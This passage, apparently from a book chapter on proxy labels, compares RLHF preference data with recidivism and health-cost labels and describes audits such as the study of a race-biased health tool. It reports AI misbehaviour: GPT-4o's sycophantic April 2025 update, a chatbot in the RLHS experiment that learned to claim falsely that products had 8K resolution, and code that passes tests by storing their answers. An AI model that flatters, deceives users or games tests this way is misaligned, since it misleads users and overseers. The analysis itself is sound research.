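Companies collect preference labels by paying people to compare a language model's answers, or by logging which answers users approve of. They then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Engineers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

### From comparisons to a trained model

A rater reads a prompt, such as a question about a skin rash, and two answers, a and b, then picks one according to the company's instructions. The label Y is 1 if the rater picks a and 0 otherwise. Y\* is 1 if a is actually more helpful.

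Next, the company fits a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r. *RENEW* (2026) sets out the usual formula, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. A lead of one point raises a's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to minimise log loss on the recorded choices, so if 73 of 100 raters chose a, the reward model will score a about one point higher. Adding ten to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter, and the answer with the top score may still be poor.

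Like the court's model, the reward model approximates an average of Y, and the calculation does not use Y\*. The scores estimate what these raters chose at the time, under these instructions. If the company hired dermatologists instead, or told its raters to check every claim before choosing, it would get different scores for the same answers.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the model's original behaviour, with a strength β. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the equation that links the reward to the best possible model under this penalty. Rearranged, it reads

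new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker penalty and harder optimisation. Some developers use a shortcut called direct preference optimisation, which substitutes this equation into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The shortcut uses the same labels, so it does nothing about a gap between Y and Y\*.

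### The choices behind a preference label

Every choice that shapes a recidivism rate has a counterpart here.

| Choice | Recidivism | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Arrest, conviction or return to prison | Choice between two answers, score on a scale, or thumbs-up |
| People recorded | Everyone released, charged or convicted in a given year | Hired raters, or the users who click a button |
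| Window | Usually one to five years | Usually the moment after reading, occasionally after the person has acted on the answer |
| Record-maker | Police, prosecutors, judges and parole officers | Raters, users or an AI judge, under instructions the company wrote |

The event used as the preference label matters because people sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher score, as psychologists have known since the 1970s. Thumbs-up ratings can also miss wrong answers, since a user who reads one and closes the window leaves no record, much as an unsolved burglary leads to no arrest.

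The choice of raters also matters somewhat. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. On average, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Traits like these explained only about 2 percent of the variation in scores. But the researchers had chosen prompts to range from harmless to plainly dangerous, so most of the variation was bound to come from the prompts.

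RLHF usually records the rater's reaction straight away. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that this trains models for immediate approval, which may differ from what users would endorse after seeing the results. A longer follow-up can only add people to the count of recidivists, but in preference data it can show that a user has come to regret a response they first approved.

### Whether raters have a preference to record

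People often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people asked the same political question months apart gave what looked like random answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that the same thing happens when raters score a language model's answers. Researchers have debated how to combine the preferences of people who disagree, but Ghafouri and colleagues want them to check first that the raters had preferences. They divide responses into four types, with examples from people who scored the same exchange more than once.

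| Type | What produced the score | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion at all | "Hello" and a polite reply, scored 10, 50 and 100 | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stood out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask a better question; interpret with caution |
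| Measurement artifact | Confusion or carelessness | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, possibly unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. Each one changes something that shouldn't matter to a person with a real preference, or looks for the same view elsewhere:

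- Temporal consistency: the rater sees the same item again later.
- Framing consistency: the rater sees the same request in different words.
- Order consistency: the rater sees the same two answers in the opposite order.
- Cross-item consistency: the rater judges different items that involve the same value.

When raters choose between two answers, temporal consistency is the share of repeated items on which a rater makes the same choice. A rater who picks at random scores about 0.5. When raters use a 100-point scale, the researchers usually treat two scores as the same if they are no more than 15 points apart.

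Few preference datasets ask one person about the same thing twice, but Ghafouri and colleagues found two, PluriHarms and PRISM, in which some people had scored pairs of similar prompts. In PRISM, people scored answers from their own conversations with language models. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if one person's scores differed by at least 15 points. By that rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

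Both percentages include differences that a sensible rater might well have intended. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had the same prompt and the same answer. Nearly all the rest had the same prompt but different answers, which a rater can reasonably score differently. The appendix also reports a rate of 55 percent in a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, but the researchers matched those pairs on prompts, so that rate has the same weakness.

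The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, the researchers expected different scores. One pair, for example, consists of a question about how a school records grades and a question about what personal details the school keeps on its pupils. Of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of scores, 106 differed in the direction the researchers had predicted.

The three pairs that they judged equivalent give a cleaner test. In these pairs, 70.8 percent of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7 percent were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways around a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Even this test depends on one researcher's opinion that the wordings are equivalent. The first reactor prompt scored 15 points higher on average than the second, so raters as a group may have seen a difference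 that the researcher didn't.

Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted the 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given clearly different scores to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because the sample included only inconsistent cases, these counts don't measure how common each type is in preference data. Most of the non-attitudes concerned greetings and thanks, where a wrong label probably does little damage.

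### When inconsistent raters change the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistency lowers harm ratings. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy, they measured how much the rater's scores varied within the theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater scored prompts on one theme no more uniformly than prompts picked at random. Most raters had ratios below 1. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

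They then simulated a company with a small budget by repeatedly drawing five raters for each of the 150 prompts and recording whether a majority scored it above 50 for harm. The paper's headline result is that removing the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. But in the appendix, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed 17 verdicts, or 11.3 percent. Using only the less consistent half changed 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, so the headline figure seems to be the sum of the two.

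Even 11 percent would matter to a company that trains a safety filter on such verdicts. But it isn't clear that the consistent raters were right. A careful rater who gives 20 to a mild privacy prompt and 90 to a severe one has widely spread scores within that theme, and so may get a high ratio. The measure can't distinguish that rater from an inconsistent one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by this measure would produce a better reward model.

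Even with better data, consistency checks also can't show whether raters are judging the intended quality. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can apply that reading consistently and pass all four checks, as can a rater who always picks the more flattering answer. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, these checks establish that a label is reliable, but a reliable label may still measure the wrong thing. To find out how raters read the instructions, a company could interview them or test whether particular items work differently for different groups.

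Ghafouri and colleagues answer the objection that statisticians can already model noisy raters, for example by estimating how reliable each person is. They reply that no model of noise can recover an opinion that never existed, and that the errors they found lean towards leniency instead of scattering evenly. They also answer the objection that errors average out over many raters. Random errors do, but if one wording makes many people more lenient, adding raters won't cancel the effect.

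A third objection is that careless raters explain all the inconsistencies, but the researchers reply that these persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the content. They also tried to predict inconsistency from age, politics and other traits and mostly failed, so a company couldn't solve the problem by screening out one type of person. Some object that repeating questions costs too much, but the researchers estimate that repeating 5 percent of items would add 250 dollars to a 5,000-dollar project. They accept that human feedback may matter less as developers turn to other training signals, though they think it remains central to safety training. They also concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in the data companies use, or how much they affect finished models. Their own extra survey had only 15 participants.

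### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A preference label can also mislead when users know exactly what they like. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company started to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

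OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

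Before the release, OpenAI ran the new version on its standard evaluation datasets, and the results generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly named sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. The company chose to trust the good results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

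The A/B test could hardly have contradicted the training signal, because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. If users reward flattery, training on their clicks makes a model more flattering, and a test that counts their clicks shows an improvement. Relying on such a test is the same mistake as validating COMPAS against another tool that predicts arrests. The expert testers instead talked to the model at length and compared its behaviour with the Model Spec, so their doubts, though vague, were better evidence than more clicks would have been.

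OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal. The company released several changes together, suspects that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, and calls its explanation an early assessment. The case is stronger evidence that approval-based tests can miss sycophancy than that thumbs-up labels caused it.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which amounts to a longer follow-up window. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to delay a launch even if A/B test results are good.

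### Immediate approval and later benefit

Experiments can test whether the replies people prefer are also good for them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three, with 2,405 participants, for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives to a chatbot, which either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those whose chatbot took their side ended up about 25 percent more convinced that they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, people rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, so a company that trained a model on those ratings would train it to agree with users.

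Whether being less willing to apologise is harmful depends on who was at fault, which the researchers couldn't know for the participants' own conflicts. The other two experiments used invented situations based on posts to a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and their effects were larger. The study compared approving replies with disapproving ones and left out neutral replies because participants tended to read them as approval. It measured what people said they would do, not whether they later apologised.

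In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a developer trains a model on immediate approval. They built an artificial shop in which a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer can't see the features and has to ask a chatbot that can. The customer's utility is −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the lowest available price divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable choice scores 1.

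The researchers trained small language models on ratings given at the end of the conversation, before the customer found out what had arrived. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when none did. The researchers then trained other models the same way, except that a simulation revealed the result of the purchase before the rating. For these models, satisfaction and utility rose together.

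In a repeat of the comparison, 200 human participants rated the chatbot once after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs, and everyone gave a second rating.

| Training labels | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome | Average utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

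Based on the first column alone, the two chatbots look almost equally good, with the deceptive one very slightly ahead. Deception is unusually easy in the shop because customers have no other source of information. Someone who asks for a recipe or a summary of a document in front of them can check much more of the answer.

Real users' clicks show a more mixed pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. Conversations with the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or decisions, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that the user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but above average where there were signs that their beliefs about reality had been. One plausible reason is that people can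 notice that they have done something they regret, while someone who has come to believe a falsehood still thinks the answer was good.

### AI judges and automatic tests

Developers often replace the human rater with another language model, which is cheaper and faster. Liang and colleagues had a larger model play the customer and make all of the comparisons used in training. Like people, it approved of false claims about products because it had to judge before seeing the outcome. Replacing people with an AI judge therefore did not change when the judgment was made. An AI judge may also be very consistent, in which case it would pass a repeat test and still approve of the wrong answers.

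For computer code, a developer can replace human ratings with automatic tests and reward any program that passes them. This label looks more like a fact than a rating does, but it is still a proxy. If the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the tests contain only three lists, a program that stores the three correct results will pass without being able to sort any other list. Like an arrest record, the label records a real event but is incomplete. The developer can add tests with new lists, whereas a court can't add arrests for burglaries that police never solved.

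### How optimisation widens the gap

Training a language model produces new answers that score highly, including some that do so only because the label differs from the intended concept. A flawed risk score also gives some defendants the wrong number, but it doesn't create more such defendants.

The equation for the optimised model shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a model answers a certain question accurately 90 percent of the time and with a flattering falsehood 10 percent of the time, and that raters prefer the falsehood 73 percent of the time, so its reward is one point higher. The table gives the share of false answers after optimisation.

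| Penalty strength β | False answers |
|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% |

Raters chose the accurate answer more than a quarter of the time, but a model trained with a weak penalty almost never gives it. Optimising hard against a slightly wrong reward can produce a model that is wrong nearly every time, whereas a court that reads a slightly wrong score makes a slightly wrong estimate.

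Optimisation also exploits mistakes in the reward model that no rater would make. The reward model has learned only from the answers that raters saw, and as the language model changes, it writes answers unlike any of those. Some will get high scores by accident. The developer can fix this by asking raters to compare the new answers and training the reward model again. Retraining doesn't help with the flattering falsehood, because raters prefer it and new comparisons would confirm the reward model's score.

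### Asking the raters again

Developers of language models can check their labels by collecting new ones, a large advantage over developers of recidivism risk tools, who cannot make police go back and investigate a burglary from three years ago. A company can show the same answer to the same rater a week later, show it to a specialist, or give raters different instructions. It can also wait to see how the model's advice turned out, for example whether the user returned a television it recommended. Tools that describe what a preference dataset encodes can help developers choose which questions to repeat, for instance if longer answers win suspiciously often.

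This weakens the argument that a developer can't learn about Y\* from features and labels alone. The argument still applies to a fixed set of comparisons, where a 73 percent preference for one answer could mean that it is better or only that it is more flattering. But the developer of a language model can often collect other data. Companies that rely on old comparisons, or on clicks from users they can't contact again, give up much of that advantage.

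### Whether there is a single concept to replace

The account of substitution assumes that Y\* exists. This is reasonable for recidivism. People can argue about which acts should count as reoffending, but once they settle on a definition, each person either committed such an act or didn't, whether or not anyone found out. It is much less obvious that there is a fact about which of two sympathetic replies to a grieving person is more helpful.

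Ghafouri and colleagues go further, suggesting that in many areas a person has no preference until someone asks. If so, a rating can't misrecord an earlier preference, because none existed. This is a serious objection to treating preference labels like arrests, but its strength depends on what raters are judging.

Some qualities are matters of fact, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Under any reasonable definition of "helpful", a model that learns to misstate such facts has learned a label instead of the concept.

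In other cases, people have stable but different wishes. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a short answer and 40 percent a long one, and each rating accurately records what that rater wants. The short answer then leads by 0.4 points. If the model started with an even split, optimisation with β at 0.1 would make about 98 percent of its answers short, so the minority would rarely get what it wants. The problem comes from treating several concepts as one, and could be fixed by letting users choose or by training on the two groups separately.

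Sometimes a person's judgement really depends on the wording or on what came to mind. It then makes little sense to ask how far the label is from the truth, but a developer can still ask whether the model should learn from that wording. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking better questions or using the answers with caution.

A company can also settle part of the matter by writing down what it wants. If it only wanted users to click thumbs-up, the click would be the intended concept and nothing would be substituted, just as nothing is when a sheriff forecasts arrests. But OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the company couldn't defend the April update that way. The model had moved away from what the company had written down while its approval ratings looked fine, which is a substitution even without agreement on what "helpful" means.

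### When preference labels are good enough

Many comparisons are easy. If one answer solves an equation and the other gets it wrong, or one is polite and the other is gibberish, most raters will choose correctly and would do so again. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences in such tasks. Even on their harder material, about 70 percent of scores for equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other.

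Their evidence may also exaggerate the problem for ordinary RLHF, because it comes from 100-point scales, while reward models usually learn from choices between answers. Someone who can't decide whether a greeting deserves 50 or 100 may still reliably prefer it to an insult. PluriHarms differs even more from ordinary RLHF, since its raters judged how harmful the prompts were and never saw answers.

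Raters who answer at random do limited damage. If 80 percent of raters with an opinion prefer answer a, and 30 percent of all raters flip a coin, answer a still gets 71 percent of the choices. Its lead in reward shrinks from about 1.4 points to 0.9 but doesn't disappear, and the developer can offset the shrinkage with a smaller β. This holds only if the errors favour neither answer. A taste for confident or flattering answers that many raters share is a structured label error, and it can reverse the order of the two answers.

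Approval also carries information. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and the ratings of Claude identified some of the conversations in which users had come to harm. The alternatives have gaps too. Automatic tests, for example, can't measure whether a reply to a grieving person is kind.

The best evidence for preference labels comes from the same experiment that shows how badly they can fail. Liang and colleagues kept the comparisons, the shop, the training algorithms and the AI judge, and changed only what the judge knew when it chose. The chatbot then stopped inventing features, and customers were as satisfied after the purchase as before it. The simulated outcomes didn't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as the chatbot's claims couldn't influence them. It helped that a purchase has a clear result within minutes. Advice about a marriage may take years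 to prove good or bad, and by then the company will have replaced the model that gave it.

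## Audits that measure the intended quantity directly

In the two-neighbourhood example, the arrest records fitted three different worlds, and more arrest records could not show which one was real. Interviews with 200 people in neighbourhood B who had no arrest in the first period probably could, if they answered honestly. About 95 of them would reoffend in World 1, 24 in World 2 and 47 in World 3. These counts differ enough that sampling error would rarely lead an auditor to the wrong world.

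### Comparing people who have the same score

An auditor who can measure the intended concept, at least roughly, for some of the people a model has scored can check for substitution in four steps:

1. Decide what users take the score to mean, and choose a measure of it other than the training label.
2. Draw a random sample of people the model has scored, including those with low scores.
3. Collect the measure for everyone in the sample.
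4. Compare groups of people who have the same score.

If the score means the same thing for two groups, people with equal scores should have about the same average Y\* in both groups. The auditor needs the scores, the new measure and a record of each person's group, but not the model's code. The sample has to include low scorers because a model trained on a bad label may have given low scores to people with serious needs.

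A modest sample is often enough because the auditor only has to estimate a few averages. Suppose patients with the same score average 4.8 illnesses in one group and 3.8 in the other, with a standard deviation of 3 in both. With 200 patients from each group, the standard error of the difference is √(9/200 + 9/200), or 0.3, so a typical 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0.4 to 1.6 illnesses. That range is wide, but it excludes zero. Even ten million billing records would give only a precise estimate of the average bill, not of the number of illnesses.

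The comparison can reveal gaps only between the groups the auditor thinks to compare. An audit by race could miss that a score understates the needs of rural patients of every race.

### A health tool trained on cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. At a large academic hospital, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

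The manufacturer had trained the tool to predict a patient's total medical costs, using the previous year's insurance claims but not race. The hospital used the score as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of those scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

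The researchers then repeated the comparison with laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, was 0.6 percentage points higher, which the researchers associate with a 30 percent difference in death rates.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They swapped White patients above the cut-off with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This often-quoted result shows how large the disparity was, but a new model might not achieve the same increase, because the simulation used patients' recorded conditions and a model has to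 predict them.

The hospital's records covered patients whether or not they joined the programme, whereas a court's data lack outcomes for people in detention. The programme could still have distorted the comparison by making its members healthier, but the researchers checked for this and ruled out a large effect.

### Why calibration to cost hid the problem

The tool would have passed a conventional fairness check, because its score was about equally well calibrated to cost for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

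Annual spending on Black patients averaged $1,801 less than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of doctors and discrimination. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the gap.

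In a simplified example, each illness leads to $2,000 of spending on a White patient and $1,600 on a Black patient. A correct forecast of $8,000 then means four illnesses for the White patient and five for the Black patient. A more accurate forecast of cost would not remove this difference.

### Retraining on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on different labels: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They tested each model on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

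| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, but none does badly on the others. A developer who looked only at the first three columns could defend any of these labels. Yet the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the first label to the last.

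Cost would be the right label for a hospital that only wanted to find expensive patients, just as arrests are for the sheriff who forecasts arrests. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that these programmes are partly meant to save money. But they point out that the programmes work mainly by preventing health crises, and increase some other costs, such as primary care.

Doctors had a say in who joined and could have corrected the scores, but they did so very little. Enrolled patients were 19.2 percent Black. Random selection at each score level would have given 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9 percent.

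After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the same features and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health and cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

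### The price of extra features

Developers can replace the label only if they have a better one for enough patients to train a model. If they have it for only a few patients, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using those patients' data to decide which features to include in a model trained on the proxy. They demonstrate this method on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer and colleagues released instead of the real data to protect patients' privacy.

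They trained two models to predict future cost. One used 150 features, including past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used only the 128 of those that described current health. They judged each model by how many of the patients it selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year.

The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size and also selected more Black patients. The 22 extra features therefore made the larger model miss more of the patients, even though they contained real information about cost. Past spending is a clear example. If two patients have the same current illnesses but the hospital spent less on one of them last year, the larger model can use that difference to predict lower spending again, while the smaller model has to give them the same score. The feature-exclusion theorem describes this danger, and the researchers could check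 for it here because the data included a measure of illness.

The result comes from synthetic data and one definition of high need, so it doesn't show that developers should always drop past costs. A developer with a few hundred properly measured patients could make the same comparison locally, though detecting a small difference between the models would require a larger sample.

### Changing only the question

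Cost and illness come from different records, so the health audit can't show how much a label depends on the question labelers are asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Judging facts, judging norms* by having people label the same items under two different questions. They wrote four simple rules, each prohibiting three features.

| Setting | What the rule prohibited |
|---|---|
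| Office or school clothing | High skin exposure; text or images; short shorts or skirts |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Dogs in flats | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscenity |

For each setting, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people who had not seen the rule said whether each of the three features was present in each item. If a person said yes to any feature, the researchers recorded a violation. Another 20 people read the rule, said whether each item broke it, and then marked the features that were their reasons.

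The two procedures should logically agree, since an item breaks the rule exactly when it has one of the features. But the factual question produced more violations in all four settings. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Suppose 12 of 20 people call a dog large, but only 8 of 20 say it breaks the rule against large dogs. A majority vote would then ban the dog if people were asked about its size, but admit it if they were asked about the rule.

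People who judged violations were also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 individual features. This suggests that having three questions, and therefore three chances to say yes, may not fully explain the result. Asking for the reasons before the verdict made no significant difference.

The second group also knew more, because they had seen the rule. The researchers therefore asked a third group the factual questions and told them the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. This group's answers still differed from the violation judgements in all four settings. The third group did not see the rule, so the experiment only nearly isolates the effect of the question's wording. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation.

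Balagopalan and colleagues also trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against violation judgements on new items. The classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly flagged more items as violations. Adding 20 to 40 percent label noise or discarding 50 to 95 percent of the data reduced accuracy by about as much.

The researchers chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the disagreement would probably be smaller for ordinary photographs. All the participants came from one online labour platform.

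### When the better measure is also a proxy

One objection to these audits is that they only compare one proxy with another. Chronic conditions enter a patient's record when a doctor diagnoses them, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) points out that diagnoses can reflect a clinician's judgement and a clinic's resources as well as disease. Instruments can be biased too. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, have systematically different errors across racial groups. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) accepts that every type of label can be biased, including expert readings and instrument measurements.

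This is true, but an audit doesn't need a perfect measure. For two groups with the same score,

gap in the measure = gap in Y\* + gap in the measure's average error

If the errors are the same on average in both groups, the last term is zero and the audit measures the true gap, however inaccurate the measure is for individuals. If the errors differ, their direction matters. Suppose that at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 6 conditions and White patients 4, and that doctors had diagnosed 80 percent of Black patients' conditions and 95 percent of White patients'. Doctors would then have recorded averages of 4.8 and 3.8, matching the hospital's actual records, and the true gap would be twice the recorded one. For the true gap to be zero, doctors would have to miss about a fifth of White patients' conditions and none of Black patients'. That seems unlikely in a health system that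 spends less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of illnesses.

A second measure can mislead an audit if it shares the label's errors. Outpatient visits, for example, depend on access to care, much as costs do. In the hospital data, Black patients averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year and White patients 4.9, although Black patients had more active chronic conditions (1.9 versus 1.2). An auditor who used visits to measure need would have concluded that Black patients were healthier.

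The blood tests strengthen the case because their results don't depend on a doctor's decision to make a diagnosis. Two measures with partly different weaknesses led to the same conclusion, which is the kind of agreement Campbell and Fiske asked for. But someone who never goes to a clinic has no bills, diagnoses or test results, so none of these records would show that person's needs.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with cost by comparing it with a different measure of need, separately for each group. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable, well-measured outcome. That is plausible if the check covered only the overall correlation between cost and illness, which is high, but the comparison by group is also a validity check.

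Need is itself a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the programme, which is what the hospital ultimately wants to know. Health systems assume that the sickest patients benefit most. Counting illnesses doesn't test that assumption, but a hospital could test it by offering places to some patients at random and later comparing their health with that of patients who weren't offered one.

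For human judgement, whether the objection applies depends on what the developer wants to automate. A developer who wants to reproduce the decisions people would make about a dress code can measure them directly by asking people whether an outfit violates it. But if the aim is to apply the rule correctly, people's leniency may itself be an error, and so may any prejudice about who is wearing the clothes. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting judgements under conditions designed to limit bias, though they admit that this costs much more than reusing old labels.

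### Recent audits

Researchers can measure speeding without relying on the police. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to receive a speeding citation. A model trained on citations would therefore exaggerate how much minority drivers speed. Location data are an unusually good second measure because their errors are unlikely to depend on whom an officer decides to stop. The researchers attribute the gap to animus against minorities, but a developer would have reason to distrust citations as a label whatever the cause.

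The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) doesn't observe taxpayers' race, so Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated a range for the racial disparity. They found that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, they trace much of the gap to a policy of looking for overclaimed refundable credits before other kinds of underpayment. If the selection algorithm targeted total underreported tax instead, and the IRS audited the same number of credit claimants, fewer of the audited taxpayers would be Black and the IRS would detect more noncompliance, though each audit would cost more.

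Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, analyzed the health cost data again, using a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the total. Their method, AEquity, estimates how many examples a small neural network would need to learn the patterns in each group's data. They applied it to the patients whom each label marked as high-risk. The estimates for Black and White patients clearly differed when the label was total cost, but the difference was not statistically significant when the label was active chronic conditions. This suggested that active chronic conditions were the fairer label, as Obermeyer and colleagues had also found.

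A small sample was enough to distinguish the labels, but similarity between groups is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of need. If the sickest Black patients mostly had diabetes and the sickest White patients mostly had cancer, even a perfect label for need would select two groups with very different illnesses.

*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) recommends a "proxy audit" before a health system adopts a tool. The developer and the health system would ask what the label measures and for whom, then check each group's scores against insurance claims linked to clinical records. The paper also recommends regular reports afterwards comparing who enrols with who needs care, because patients who are offered a place may not trust the programme or speak the caller's language.

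## Audits when the intended quantity cannot be observed

The health audit worked because hospitals record diagnoses and blood tests separately from bills. Courts have no comparable record of reoffending, and a developer may have only arrest, conviction and prison files. An auditor can't learn from those files how often people reoffend, but can use them to test how much a model's decisions depend on the choice of label, or whether its scores predict something they shouldn't. An auditor can also calculate how much unrecorded crime there would have to be for a claim about the model to be wrong.

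### Training on one label and scoring against others

A developer with several plausible labels can compare them by *outcome cross-validation*:

1. List the recorded outcomes that could reasonably stand for the intended concept.
2. Train a separate model on each, using the same people and the same features.
3. On held-out cases, score every model against every outcome.
4. Compare the people whom each model selects.

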